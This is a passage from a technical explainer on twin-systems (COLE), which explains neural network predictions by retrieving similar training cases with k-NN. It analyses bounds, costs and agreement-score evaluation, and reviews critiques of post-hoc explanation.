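f(x) − f(q) = Σᵢ (cᵢ(x) − cᵢ(q))

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of n numbers is never larger than √n times the square root of the sum of their squares. That second quantity is the distance between the two contribution vectors, so

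|f(x) − f(q)| ≤ √n · ‖c(x) − c(q)‖

The right-hand side of the inequality contains the distance that k-NN minimises. In the worked example, t2 and the query both belong to class A, and their scores differ by 0.25, which is within the bound of √2 × 0.43, or about 0.6.

For a sigmoid network, this also gives a guarantee about the predicted class. The network predicts one class when the score before the sigmoid is positive and the other when it is negative. If a query scores 3, any stored case with a negative score must have contributions at least 3/√n away from the query's. That distance is 0.75 with 16 features and about 0.27 with 127. The guarantee weakens as features are added, though the worst case arises only when every contribution differs by the same amount in the same direction.

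A small activation distance also limits the change in score, with the length of the weight vector replacing √n in the bound. But this bound is loose when a few weights are large, and a search by activation distance doesn't distinguish differences that change the score a lot from those that barely change it, which was the problem with t1.

The argument carries over to a deep network if the contributions add up to the output minus a constant. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT satisfy this if every case uses the same baseline, apart from small errors in approximating the integral for integrated gradients. LRP and value times slope do not, because the share that goes to the biases varies from case to case. For example, the capped network outputs 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2, but both methods give the feature a contribution of 0 in each case, so the distance between the two cases is 0 even though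 their outputs differ.

The guarantee covers less when there are several classes. Each case's contributions add up to the score of its own predicted class, so for two cases with different predicted classes the inequality compares the scores of different classes, which means little. For two cases with the same predicted class, it limits the difference in that class's score, but the scores of the other classes could still be quite different.

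The inequality works in only one direction, so two cases with the same score can have very different contributions. For example, contributions of (4, 0) and (0, 4) both add up to 4, but the vectors are about 5.7 apart. COLE will not retrieve a case that reached the same score through different features, which is desirable if the retrieved case is meant to show why the network gave its answer.

### Computing costs

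Most of the computation happens before the first query, because COLE has to attribute the output for every training case. Kenny and Keane ran their code on a MacBook Pro with a 2.9 GHz Intel Core i5 and 16 GB of memory. The Connect-4 dataset, which has 67,557 board positions with 126 features, took about 40 seconds, or 0.6 milliseconds per position. CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, took about 6,613 seconds (an hour and fifty minutes) with 1,000 latent features per image, or a tenth of a second per photograph.

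After that, computing a new query's contributions took less than 30 seconds, and the search took less than 0.05 seconds. The 30-second figure is an upper limit and looks high beside a tenth of a second per photograph, so much of it may be setup time for the calculation. A system that has to answer while someone waits would benefit from reducing it.

The stored vectors for CIFAR-10 come to 60 million numbers, or about 240 megabytes at the usual four bytes each. They depend on the network's weights, so the designer has to recompute all of them after retraining it.

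The choice of attribution method affects computing time far more than the search does. DeepLIFT and LRP need roughly one forward and one backward pass per case, integrated gradients needs many, and the shortcut for a single linear layer needs only the forward pass and a multiplication. Methods that repeatedly alter the input are too slow for large datasets. Kenny, Delaney and Keane found that running LIME with its default settings on all of ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs, would take over a year.

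## Measuring how closely the twin tracks the network

The inequality in the previous section guarantees a similar score for any stored case whose contributions are close to the query's. A designer still has to check how close the nearest case in a real dataset is and whether the network puts it in the same class as the query.

According to Keane and Kenny, less than a handful of papers before 2019 had seriously examined which weighting scheme describes a network best. The Korean group judged its weighting methods mainly by how accurately the weighted k-NN predicted the recorded labels, which suits a forecasting system. But if the network misclassifies a query, a good twin should misclassify it in the same way, because it is meant to find the cases that fit the network's answer.

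### The agreement score

*Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning* introduced a simple measure, the agreement score. The tester runs the network and the k-NN system on the same M test cases and counts the matches:

agreement = (1/M) · Σ [t(q) = f(q)]

Here f(q) is the class the network predicts for test case q, t(q) is the class that wins the vote among q's nearest neighbours, and the bracket equals 1 when the two match and 0 when they don't. The tester needs the reasoner's vote only for this comparison, and nobody uses it in a working twin.

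If a network sorts 1,000 loan applications into good and bad risks and the twin assigns the same class to 960 of them, the score is 0.96. The score doesn't depend on whether the applicants later repaid, so a twin scores higher by repeating the network's mistakes than by correcting them.

The score means little without a baseline, since two systems can agree by chance. If each puts 90% of applicants in the same class but their decisions are otherwise independent, they will still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases.

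The score also does not reflect how close the vote was. With five neighbours, a 3–2 vote for the network's class counts the same as a 5–0 vote, although in the first case the user would see two examples from other classes. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), which reviews the use of k-NN to interpret language models, describes a measure that keeps this information. This is the conformity score, the percentage of a query's nearest neighbours that belong to the class the model predicted. With a single neighbour, the average conformity over the test set equals the agreement score.

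### The protocol of 2019

Kenny and Keane wanted a test in which better weights would reliably produce higher agreement. They arranged it in four steps.

1. Choose datasets with many features on which unweighted k-NN has fairly low test accuracy.
2. Train a network on the same data and confirm that it is more accurate.
3. Temporarily remove the training cases that the network misclassifies.
4. Extract feature weights from the network, apply them in the k-NN search, and compute the agreement score.

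The first two steps leave room for the weights to improve agreement. Two models disagree whenever one is right and the other is wrong, so if their accuracies are a and b, they can agree on at most 1 − |a − b| of the test cases. A k-NN system that is right 75% of the time and a network that is right 95% of the time can agree on at most 80%. Since both learned from the same data, the network's advantage presumably comes from having learned which features matter, and weights that capture this should raise the agreement. On a dataset where plain k-NN already matched the network, good and bad weights would score about the same.

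The third step removes misclassified training cases, such as the 6 in the previous section that the network classified as a 0. Such a case can be the right neighbour for a query that the network also classifies as a 0, but it votes with its recorded label, 6, so the test counts a disagreement. Every label that remains then matches the network's prediction, so any disagreement must come from the search.

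The test set keeps all its cases, including those the network gets wrong.

### Seven tabular datasets

The first experiment used networks with a single hidden layer. Three of the datasets have more than two classes: Connect-4 (board positions from the game, classified by outcome), Nursery (applications to nursery schools, classified by priority) and Thyroid Disease. The other four are for yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a credit customer will default. The baseline was unweighted k-NN on the raw features.

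| Dataset | Classes | Features | k | Baseline | Sensitivity | Perturbation | Connection weights | Local linear model | COLE, LRP | COLE, integrated gradients | COLE, DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect-4 | several | 126 | 5 | 0.812 | 0.849 | 0.861 | – | 0.834 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Thyroid Disease | several | 21 | 5 | 0.988 | 0.985 | 0.974 | – | 0.983 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
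| Nursery | several | 27 | 1 | 0.790 | 0.966 | 0.943 | – | 0.878 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Adult Census | two | 16 | 1 | 0.987 | 0.982 | 0.991 | 0.989 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.989 | 0.991 |
| Credit Default | two | 24 | 1 | 0.971 | 0.985 | 0.987 | 0.983 | 0.985 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.990 |
| Bank Marketing | two | 127 | 10 | 0.936 | 0.964 | 0.939 | 0.934 | 0.934 | 0.960 | 0.964 | 0.967 |
| Breast Cancer | two | 30 | 2 | 0.895 | 0.877 | 0.947 | 0.912 | 0.930 | 0.930 | 0.965 | 0.983 |
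| Mean | | | | 0.911 | 0.944 | 0.949 | 0.954 | 0.933 | 0.979 | 0.987 | 0.990 |

All three versions of COLE had higher averages than every other method. The version with DeepLIFT had the highest average, and no other method beat it on any dataset.

The averages are less informative about the other methods. Connection weights were among the weaker methods on the four two-class datasets, averaging 0.954 against 0.966 for perturbation and 0.960 for the local linear model. That 0.954 is still the highest average among the older techniques because it covers only those four datasets, where the baseline averaged 0.947.

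Kenny and Keane also conclude that local methods do better on average than global ones. Their figures support this only for COLE, because the local linear model had the lowest mean of the seven weighting methods.

COLE's advantage over the baseline comes mostly from Nursery and Connect-4. With DeepLIFT, agreement rose by 0.210 on Nursery and 0.188 on Connect-4, together 72% of the improvement across all seven datasets. The number of classes doesn't fully explain this, because Thyroid Disease also has several classes and gained only 0.012. Excluding Nursery and Connect-4, mean agreement rose from 0.955 to 0.986. On Adult Census, agreement rose from 0.987 to 0.991, or four more matches per thousand test cases.

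Nursery shows why plain k-NN can do so badly. The standard version of the dataset has eight categorical attributes and contains every possible combination of their values exactly once. The 27 features are those values turned into yes-or-no columns. A query therefore has up to 19 neighbours that differ from it in one attribute, and unweighted k-NN ranks them all as equally near. One of the attributes is the family's health, and a bad enough value determines the class whatever the other attributes are. With k = 1, the baseline may well pick a neighbour that differs in that attribute. Weighting the features makes neighbours that differ only in a minor attribute rank as nearer. A single global set of weights accounts for most of the improvement here, since sensitivity alone reached 0.966.

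On Connect-4, the global methods closed at most about a quarter of the gap. This fits the argument for local weights, since a square's importance depends on what occupies the squares around it. But the local linear model did worse than both global methods, so local weights help only if they are good.

In 8 of the 46 comparisons with the unweighted baseline, the weighted search agreed with the network less often than the baseline did. Three of those eight used sensitivity, the weighting method the Korean group favoured.

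On Thyroid Disease and Adult Census, steps in the protocol also conflict. The first step calls for datasets on which plain k-NN is weak, but a baseline agreement of 0.987 is possible only if k-NN's accuracy is within 1.3 percentage points of the network's. Removing the misclassified training cases probably improved plain k-NN so much on these datasets that the weights could add little.

COLE's agreement was highest on the datasets with several classes. Kenny and Keane suggest that the extra weights in a softmax layer help to separate the classes. Describing each case by its own predicted class pushes cases from different classes apart, as in the worked example with two classes. A single sigmoid output doesn't separate them this way, so a query that scores just above zero can lie beside a stored case that scores just below it. Kenny and Keane infer from this that softmax may be better even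 for two classes, though the two-class networks in their experiment all used a sigmoid.

The global methods make no use of the network's prediction for the query, so COLE also has more information than they do.

### Image networks

The second experiment searched for nearest cases in the latent layer of image classifiers. The baseline was k-NN on that layer's activations, essentially Caruana's method from 1999. The only weighted method was COLE with DeepLIFT, which had performed best in the first experiment. Every test used k = 1. The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), MNIST-Fashion (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10.

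| Dataset | Latent features | Baseline | COLE, DeepLIFT | Disagreements per 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 128 | 0.9962 | 0.9999 | 38 → 1 |
| MNIST-Fashion | 128 | 0.9517 | 0.9992 | 483 → 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 0.8107 | 0.9972 | 1,893 → 28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 0.7832 | 0.9999 | 2,168 → 1 |
| CIFAR-10, transferred features | 1,000 | 0.7048 | 0.9838 | 2,952 → 162 |
| Mean | | 0.849 | 0.996 | |

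The baseline did well on digits and got worse as the images became harder to classify. It also got slightly worse on CIFAR-10 when the latent layer grew from 128 to 1,000 features, while COLE improved. One would expect this if many of the added activations had little effect on the prediction, because an unweighted search gives every activation equal weight.

The last row is closest to how people often build classifiers in practice. Its features came from InceptionResNetV2, which was trained on ImageNet and not adjusted to CIFAR-10. Without weights, the nearest neighbour belonged to a class other than the predicted one almost three times in ten. Kenny and Keane think adjusting the extractor to CIFAR-10 would probably have brought both scores closer to 1.

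These gains are larger than those on tabular data and don't depend on one or two datasets. However, this experiment left out the methods that need less computation and had partly closed the gap in the first experiment. A single set of global weights on the latent features might have recovered much of the difference.

### How far to trust the numbers

Kenny and Keane tested each dataset on a single split into training and test data, with 10% to 33% of the cases in the test set. They didn't use cross-validation (repeating the test over several different splits), explaining that they only wanted to know how well one system mapped onto the other, whatever the split. They also chose splits "to challenge" the unweighted baseline. When a method does unusually badly on one split, that is partly bad luck, and it would likely do somewhat better on a new one. The baseline scores are therefore probably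 a little too low, and the gains a little too large.

The effect of the random split depends on the size of the test set. The Connect-4 test set held at least 6,700 positions, and COLE's gain of nearly 19 percentage points there amounts to more than 1,200 additional matches. The baseline's score would typically vary by about half a point across random test sets of that size, so the choice of split could not explain the gain.

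Breast Cancer is at the other extreme. The paper doesn't give the size of its test set, but all eight scores are within a thousandth of a multiple of 1/57, and 57 is a tenth of the 569 cases in the standard 30-feature version of the dataset. If the test set had 57 cases, COLE with DeepLIFT matched the network on 56 of them, COLE with integrated gradients on 55 and the baseline on 51. The two versions of COLE would then differ by one patient, and COLE with DeepLIFT would lead the baseline by five. If those five were the only cases on which COLE with DeepLIFT and the baseline differed, chance alone would give all five to the same method one time in sixteen.

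The paper gives no error bars, so a reader can't make this kind of estimate for every dataset. It seems safe to conclude that when plain k-NN tracks a network badly, COLE tracks it much better. The evidence for ranking the three attribution methods within COLE is much weaker, since their overall means are only 0.011 apart.

The choice of k raises a smaller doubt. For each dataset, Kenny and Keane picked the value that gave the best general performance across the weighting methods, while keeping it as low as they could. All the methods shared this k, so none got a setting tuned to itself. But the paper doesn't mention separate validation data, so k may have been picked on the same test cases that produced the scores. The values 2 and 10 also allow tied votes, which the software has to break by some rule unrelated to the weights.

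For anyone building a twin, the most important limitation is that the experiments left out misclassified training cases. Kenny and Keane reran both experiments with those cases included. Agreement was worse overall, but the ranking of the methods stayed nearly the same. The reruns are closer to a working twin, because a designer who wants to show users the network's real training data would keep all of it, but the paper gives no figures for them.

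Suppose a network misclassifies 5% of its training cases, and the twin retrieves one neighbour. If queries land on misclassified cases about as often as on any others, around 5% of the votes will carry a label that differs from the network's prediction for that case. A twin that scored 0.99 in the clean test would then score roughly 0.94 in use. The loss should be larger for a network that makes many errors on its training data and close to nothing for one that has fitted it almost perfectly. A designer can avoid the loss by using the network's predicted class as each stored case's vote, although the user would still see the confusing labels.

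### Tests since 2019

In 2021, Kenny and Keane published a longer journal paper that extended the tests to BERT, a language model from Google. BERT is a transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models. In another paper that year, Keane and colleagues cite the 2019 and 2021 studies as evidence that contribution weighting works for both classification and regression and across a variety of networks. They also treat the closer match in predictions as credible evidence that the twin has captured how the network decides, but the score alone can't establish that.

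That evidence is harder to judge for regression, because the 2019 paper mentions comparable results on five regression datasets without reporting them. The agreement score can't be applied directly to such data, since two systems that predict prices will almost never produce exactly the same number. A tester would need something like the average gap between the two predictions.

Kenny's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Artificial Neural Networks With Post-Hoc Explanation-By-Example* (2022), claims more broadly that twin-systems find nearest neighbours with higher fidelity to the network than any other state-of-the-art method. The 2019 tables support this claim in comparisons with unweighted k-NN, three global weightings and one local linear model.

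Later work by the Dublin researchers addressed other questions. In 2023, Kenny and colleagues moved to ImageNet and a dataset of bird photographs, but they tested which regions of an image mattered to the classifier and didn't measure agreement between twin and network. They warned that earlier methods tied to particular architectures would fail on transformers that classify images. One of their own two algorithms requires only a latent vector followed by a linear layer, which a transformer classifier normally has, but their experiments used convolutional networks. In 2025, Ford and Keane still described the twin-system framework as a convolutional network paired with k-NN.

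No agreement test on a transformer or a language model seems to have appeared since the one on BERT, though there is no obvious obstacle to running one on classifiers. The k-NN methods in the 2021 review of language processing already run every training example through a trained model, store the internal representations and search them at test time. This is the unweighted baseline, and a tester could add contributions to it.

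A twin for a model that generates text would be much larger. The model predicts one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so each possible next token is a class, and every position in the training text is a case. With 1,000 numbers per case, as in the larger CIFAR-10 test, storing the cases for a trillion tokens would take four petabytes. A designer could store a sample, but the agreement score might then be low only because the sample missed the relevant text, even if the weights were good.

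## What a high agreement score does and does not show

In *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, Kenny and Keane argue that if the weights describe the network well, similar cases will cluster together, the weighted k-NN will copy the network's classifications, and the nearest neighbours will share the features that decided the query's class. COLE's twins had a mean agreement with the network of 0.990 on tabular data and 0.996 on images, from which Kenny and Keane infer that the weights have high fidelity. Keane and colleagues make the larger claim that a single case-based proxy can stand in for a whole network and mimic its "predictive logic".

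Any search that already has the network's answer for the query can produce high agreement, so a high score is not enough to conclude that the weights are good.

### A control that uses only the predicted class

A retriever can get a perfect agreement score without using any feature weights. It could run the network on the query and show the user a random training case that the network puts in the same class. Kenny and Keane's protocol removes the training cases that the network misclassifies, so the random case's label always matches the network's prediction. This retriever scores exactly 1.0, and would have matched or beaten COLE on all twelve of their tests. But if the network turns down a customer for low income, the retriever might show them someone who was turned down for missed payments.

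Unweighted k-NN and the global weighting methods can't score well this way, because their distances don't use the network's prediction for the query. So when sensitivity raised agreement on Nursery, the gain had to come from the weights.

COLE's vectors contain information about the network's prediction, because each one holds the contributions to the class predicted for that case. If the network has a single sigmoid output, the contributions are instead to a score whose sign gives the class.

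Some of COLE's lead over the other methods may therefore come from information about the class, and the published figures don't show how much. An evaluator could measure this by describing every stored case by its contributions to the query's predicted class and rerunning the tests. The 2019 attribution function already returns contributions for every class, so this would mainly require more storage.

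### The same contributions in two classes

Class information in the vectors doesn't guarantee agreement either. For example, a softmax classifier with two inputs, no hidden layer and no bias could have weights (1, −1) to class A and (1.2, −1.45) to class B.

| Input | Score for A | Score for B | Predicted class | Contributions to predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1 | 0.95 | A | (2, −1) |
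| (5/3, 20/29) | 0.98 | 1 | B | (2, −1) |

The two cases belong to different classes, but the distance between their contribution vectors is zero. If the first is the query and the second is in the store, COLE treats the second as a perfect match and shows the user a case of class B to explain a prediction of class A. This happens because the vector records how much each feature added to a score, but not which class the score was for.

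Such a coincidence is easy to construct with two features but must be rare with 128 or 1,000 activations, which is consistent with COLE's near-perfect scores on images.

Searching only the cases from the predicted class, as the later version COLE-HP does, removes the problem. It also makes the agreement score useless for judging COLE-HP, because once the misclassified training cases are removed, the score is 1.0 whatever weights the search uses.

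### Similar scores and similar reasons

The same-class control doesn't take into account how strongly the network favoured the class. For a borrower with a 55% predicted probability of default, it may well retrieve a borrower with a 99% probability. An evaluator can test for this by averaging the gap between the class probabilities of the query and the retrieved case over the test set, then comparing that average with the control's. COLE should have a smaller average gap than the control, but in a softmax network the comparison should cover every class, because COLE limits only the gap in the predicted class's score.

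Two cases can have similar scores for different reasons. Suppose a network has one sigmoid output, and someone replaces its attribution method with a sham that credits the whole score to the first feature and nothing to the rest. The contributions still add up to the score, and since only the first one varies, the search retrieves the stored case with the closest score. The twin and the network can then disagree only on queries so near the decision boundary that the closest stored score lies on the other side. Agreement will be close to 1.0 and the gap in scores close to zero, although the attribution is nonsense.

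A high agreement score therefore can't validate the attribution method inside COLE, and there are reasons to want it validated. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that widely used attribution methods can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a network behaves. Their main example is SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features. Oh also lists integrated gradients, one of the three methods Kenny and Keane tried in COLE, among general-purpose methods that can be less reliable than methods chosen for a particular task.

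A more direct test would be to pick a feature with a large contribution in both the query and the retrieved case, change it by the same amount in each, and compare how the two outputs change. In the network that computes the absolute value of its one feature, COLE treats x = 2 and x = −2 as identical. Adding 0.5 to x raises the first output from 2 to 2.5 and lowers the second from 2 to 1.5, so the test would reveal a difference that shows up in neither the agreement score nor the gap in scores.

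### Whether the network learned from the retrieved case

Keane and Kenny discuss a network that took a handwritten 6 for a 0. They write that it judged reasonably "on the basis of its experience", because its training data included zeros that look like cursive 6s. Retrieval doesn't test this causal claim. The search compares contributions that the trained network produces, and the network can also produce them for images it has never seen. If the store also held images that weren't used in training, one of them could come out as the nearest neighbour.

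To test the claim, one would delete the retrieved case, retrain the network and check whether the prediction changes. Even this can mislead when the data contain several similar cases. Deleting one of three odd-looking zeros may not change the prediction because the other two remain, even if deleting all three would change it from 0 back to 6. Retraining for every query usually takes too much computation, so in 2017 Koh and Liang proposed using influence functions, which estimate how much the network's error on the query would grow if a given training case were missing.

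Kenny and colleagues came closer to a causal test in 2023. They hid the matched regions of the training images, continued training the network on the altered images, and measured how far its test accuracy fell. A drop in accuracy shows that the network relies on such regions in general, but it doesn't show that a particular prediction depends on a particular training case.

### Three minimal tests

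Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, put fourteen ways of choosing a similar training case through three tests.

The identical class test requires the retrieved case to have the class that the network predicts for the query. Its success rate is the same as the agreement score with one neighbour. Hanawa and colleagues treat the test as a minimal requirement and as a test of plausibility, meaning whether an explanation could convince a user. For example, users would not accept a picture of a dog as the reason for classifying another picture as a cat. Kenny and Keane, however, treat the same success rate as evidence of fidelity.

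An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Hanawa and colleagues check this with a model randomisation test that Adebayo and colleagues devised in 2018 for a different kind of explanation. The test ranks all the training cases by similarity to the query twice, once with the trained network and once with a network whose weights are random. If the two rankings are nearly the same, the ranking barely depends on what the network has learned.

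The identical subclass test checks whether the retrieved case shares the query's original class, which is finer than the class the network predicts. The tester assigns the original classes at random to two new ones, A and B, and trains the network to tell only A from B. If cats and frogs are both in A, a good search should still return a cat when the query is a cat. The test uses only queries that the network classifies correctly, and it makes sense only if the network still distinguishes the original classes internally. Hanawa and colleagues confirmed in preliminary experiments that theirs did.

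The experiments used six datasets of images, text and tables, with logistic regression and deep networks. Each test ran ten times with 500 test cases. The table gives average success rates for seven of the fourteen methods.

| How the search compares cases | Randomisation test | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between raw inputs | Failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Distance in the last hidden layer | Passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
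| Distance across all hidden layers | Failed | 0.848 | 0.691 |
| Dot product in the last hidden layer | Failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Influence function | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Dot product of gradients | Passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Cosine of gradients | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

A case's gradient is a list of how the network's error on that case would change with each weight. The cosine measure counts two cases as similar when training on either would move the weights in the same direction, regardless of how far. The dot product and influence functions also give higher scores to cases with larger gradients. With these two measures, a few training cases with very large gradients came up repeatedly for queries of every class. Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine.

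The gradient cosine succeeds almost perfectly on the class test because its calculation uses the classes of the two cases being compared. For a linear softmax classifier, Hanawa and colleagues show that it is the product of the cosine between the inputs and the cosine between the residuals. The residual is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with a 1 for the case's class and 0 elsewhere. The residual cosine can be negative only when the two cases belong to different classes. For the query, the calculation uses the class that the network predicts, so the network's answer enters the search much as it does in COLE.

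Success on the subclass test was around chance when cases were ranked by the residual cosine alone. With two classes, the residuals have the form (−a, a) for one class and (b, −b) for the other, with a and b positive. The cosine is then 1 for every training case of the query's class. Success was around chance because a search that can't rank any of these cases above another amounts to drawing at random from the predicted class.

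The same-class control therefore scores perfectly on the class test and poorly on the subclass test. With the ten classes of CIFAR-10 split into two groups of five, it would score 1.0 and 0.2. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024), which describes a method for tracing predictions back to training data, reuses both tests with a less demanding baseline. It gives the expected score of a random search on each as 1/C, where C is the number of equally common classes, or 0.1 with ten classes. That is a fair minimum for a search that uses no information about the network, but a search that uses the predicted class should have to beat the control.

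The subclass test doesn't measure faithfulness either. The distance between raw inputs doesn't use the network, yet it did about as well on this test as the distance in the last hidden layer. The randomisation test catches that failure, but the same-class control would pass the randomisation test because a random order doesn't correlate with anything, so an evaluator needs both the subclass test and the randomisation test.

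Hanawa and colleagues did not include contribution vectors among their fourteen methods, so their results don't show how COLE would do on subclasses.

### Checks for a working twin

Two accurate models agree on most cases because both are right. If a network and a k-NN system each classify 98% of the test cases correctly, they must agree on at least 96%, even if they learned from different data and use different features. An evaluator can remove this effect by computing agreement only on the cases that the network gets wrong. A k-NN system that has learned the task but not the network's behavior will tend to classify those cases correctly and so disagree with the network.

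This check works for unweighted k-NN and for global weights. It is of little use for COLE, because the same-class control repeats all the network's mistakes and so scores 1.0 again. The check also gives few cases to count. If a network misclassifies 2% of 1,000 test cases, there are only 20, and a difference between 18 matches and 16 could easily be chance.

The evaluator should also keep the misclassified training cases and compare the twin's score with the control. If misclassified cases make up 5% of the store, a random case from the predicted class has the matching label about 95% of the time, so a twin that scores 0.93 does worse than the control. Hanawa and colleagues kept every training case, and the cosine of gradients still reached 0.996.

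When the network is randomised as a test, the retrieved cases are more informative than the agreement score. The score would be misleading, because a faithful twin of an untrained network ought to agree with that network's arbitrary predictions. If the trained and untrained networks lead to much the same neighbours, the cases reflect the data and have little to do with what the network learned.

### The objection to explaining a model with a second model

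In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin of Duke University objects to ever explaining one model with another, arguing that such explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the original model completely, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who can't tell when it is wrong can't trust any of it. Rudin considers it more important that a second model may make almost identical predictions using completely different features.

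Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. A rule that predicts arrest whenever someone is black could reproduce many of the predictions of a model that never uses race.

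The first argument doesn't quite fit a twin. COLE has to run the network on every query to get its contributions, so even a twin with perfect agreement can't replace the network. But this dependence also weakens the case for calling the twin a proxy. If a separate model reached the same answers on its own, that would be better evidence that it had captured the network's logic than agreement from a search that starts with the network's answer. The problem of a proxy being wrong in a tenth of cases is also less serious for twins, because the designer can see when the retrieved case has a different class from the network's prediction and withhold it.

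COLE partly answers Rudin's point about features, which is the serious one. If a network's output doesn't depend on race, integrated gradients gives race a contribution of zero, so race can't affect which cases COLE retrieves. This follows from the definition of the contributions, and a high agreement score is no further evidence for it. But the user still sees the whole retrieved case, including race, and may draw the wrong conclusion from it.

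Rudin recommends using a model that people can read in the first place. She reports that on structured data with meaningful features, such models often lose negligible accuracy, and that a list of three rules using only age and number of past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. For tables like those in Kenny and Keane's first experiment, a designer should try a readable model before building a twin.

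An explanation with high fidelity can also be deliberately deceptive. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) constructed explanations that hid a model's biases, and their study with domain experts showed that such explanations can mislead people into trusting the model. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) examines the use of explanations to make a model look fairer than it is. It reports readable stand-in models that closely matched a black box, even for groups of people outside the data used to build them, while looking much less unfair than the black box.

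A lender could also easily mislead people with a twin. Any choice among the training cases of the predicted class scores 1.0, so the lender could search all the other rejected applicants for one whose case makes a rejection look innocent. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that large differences in fidelity between subgroups can be a warning sign, although some difference is inevitable with any imperfect stand-in. Reporting a twin's agreement by subgroup takes little effort and is worth doing, but it wouldn't catch this lender, whose twin agrees perfectly in every subgroup. A fixed retrieval rule that an outsider can rerun would be a better safeguard.

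*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) is more pessimistic about disputes between the provider of an explanation and its recipient. It argues that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so the recipient has no basis for contesting the explanation. The argument applies only when the two sides have opposing interests, as a bank and a rejected applicant do. A farmer with a grass forecast is not usually in that position.

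A model can match a network's predictions closely and still predict real outcomes less accurately than the network does. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) shows this with linear stand-ins for neural networks. On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the stand-in accounted for 92% of the variation in the network's predictions but only 67% of the variation in actual costs. The network accounted for 87% of the variation in actual costs, and a linear model fitted directly to the data accounted for 78%. On Californian house prices, the stand-in matched the network about equally well in middle-income areas and in the richest tenth. It predicted prices worse than the network in the middle-income areas but better in the richest tenth, where the network was outside the range of its training data.

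These experiments involve regression and linear models, and the insurance result has no error bars. The reasoning still applies to twin-systems, because a high agreement score does not show that the predictions are correct.

### Replies to the objection

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model's reasoning but argue that they still have value. People rely on human experts' explanations even though these often don't match how the experts reached their judgements, and science uses idealised models that are literally false. On this view, a doctor needs functional understanding, such as being able to predict how the output would change if the patient's data changed. The paper cites a 2021 experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations improved this ability, and a 2024 study by Senoner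 and colleagues in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions with highlighted X-rays than with the black-box system alone.

Functional understanding is a sensible standard, and people can be tested against it. It also separates a good twin from the same-class control, because a random rejected applicant gives a customer almost no idea of what would change the decision, while a case that the network rejected for similar reasons might. The radiology result is weaker support for twins, because those doctors saw highlighted regions of the X-ray and no past cases.

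Oh defends approximate explanations if they come with stated limits and empirical validation, but concedes that researchers rarely have a true explanation to validate them against. Oh also separates understanding a model from understanding the thing it models. Someone selling a house mostly wants to understand house prices, and recent sales help with that however the network set its price, so a modest agreement score would do little harm. A customer who asks why a bank's network turned them down wants to understand the model, and even with an agreement score of 1.0, the explanation could show them someone the network turned down for a different reason.

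## Choosing between a twin and other ways of finding explanatory examples

Twin-systems and several newer methods find explanatory cases in different ways, though a user shown a past case beside a result could not tell from the screen which method found it. A designer can compare the methods by asking which model makes the prediction, what the search compares when it ranks cases as similar, and what links the retrieved case to the prediction. In a COLE twin, the network makes the prediction, the search compares contributions, and the link is that close contributions limit the difference in score.

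Some designers don't need a network. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) tests ways to detect malicious alterations hidden in chip designs. One method classifies each gate in a circuit by plain k-NN on five named features, then shows the five nearest training gates with the name, version and line number of the circuit they came from. The paper reports 96.51% average correspondence between the predictions and the neighbours' classes. Because those neighbours vote on the prediction, this figure mostly reflects how one-sided the votes were, though the paper takes it as a sign that the justifications are reliable.

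### Searching on activations

Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020), in *How Can I Explain This to You?*, wanted to include explanation by example in a survey of explanation methods, found no ready-made tool, and wrote one called ExMatchina. It takes the activations at a network's last convolutional layer and returns the training cases whose activations have the highest cosine similarity to the query's:

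cos(q, t) = Σᵢ aᵢ(q) · aᵢ(t) / (‖a(q)‖ · ‖a(t)‖)

Here aᵢ is the value of activation i, and the denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths. ExMatchina searches the network's training data without changing the network, so it is a twin in the same sense as Caruana's 1999 proposal. Keane and colleagues class it as an activation-based method, and they contrast such methods with their own use of contributions.

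In the worked example with two classes, using contributions changes which case is retrieved. The query's activations were (1, 3), and the network put it in class A. Its cosine similarity is 0.99 with t1, at (0.6, 3), and 0.95 with t2, at (1.1, 1.5). ExMatchina's rule doesn't use the weights, so it would retrieve t1, a case of class B, while COLE, which compares contributions, retrieves t2.

Cosine similarity also ignores the length of the vectors. A stored case at (0.5, 1.5) matches the query perfectly, although its score for class A is 2.15 and the query's is 4.3. If class B had a bias of 1, the network would still put the query in class A, by 4.3 to 4, but it would put the stored case in class B, by 2.5 to 2.15.

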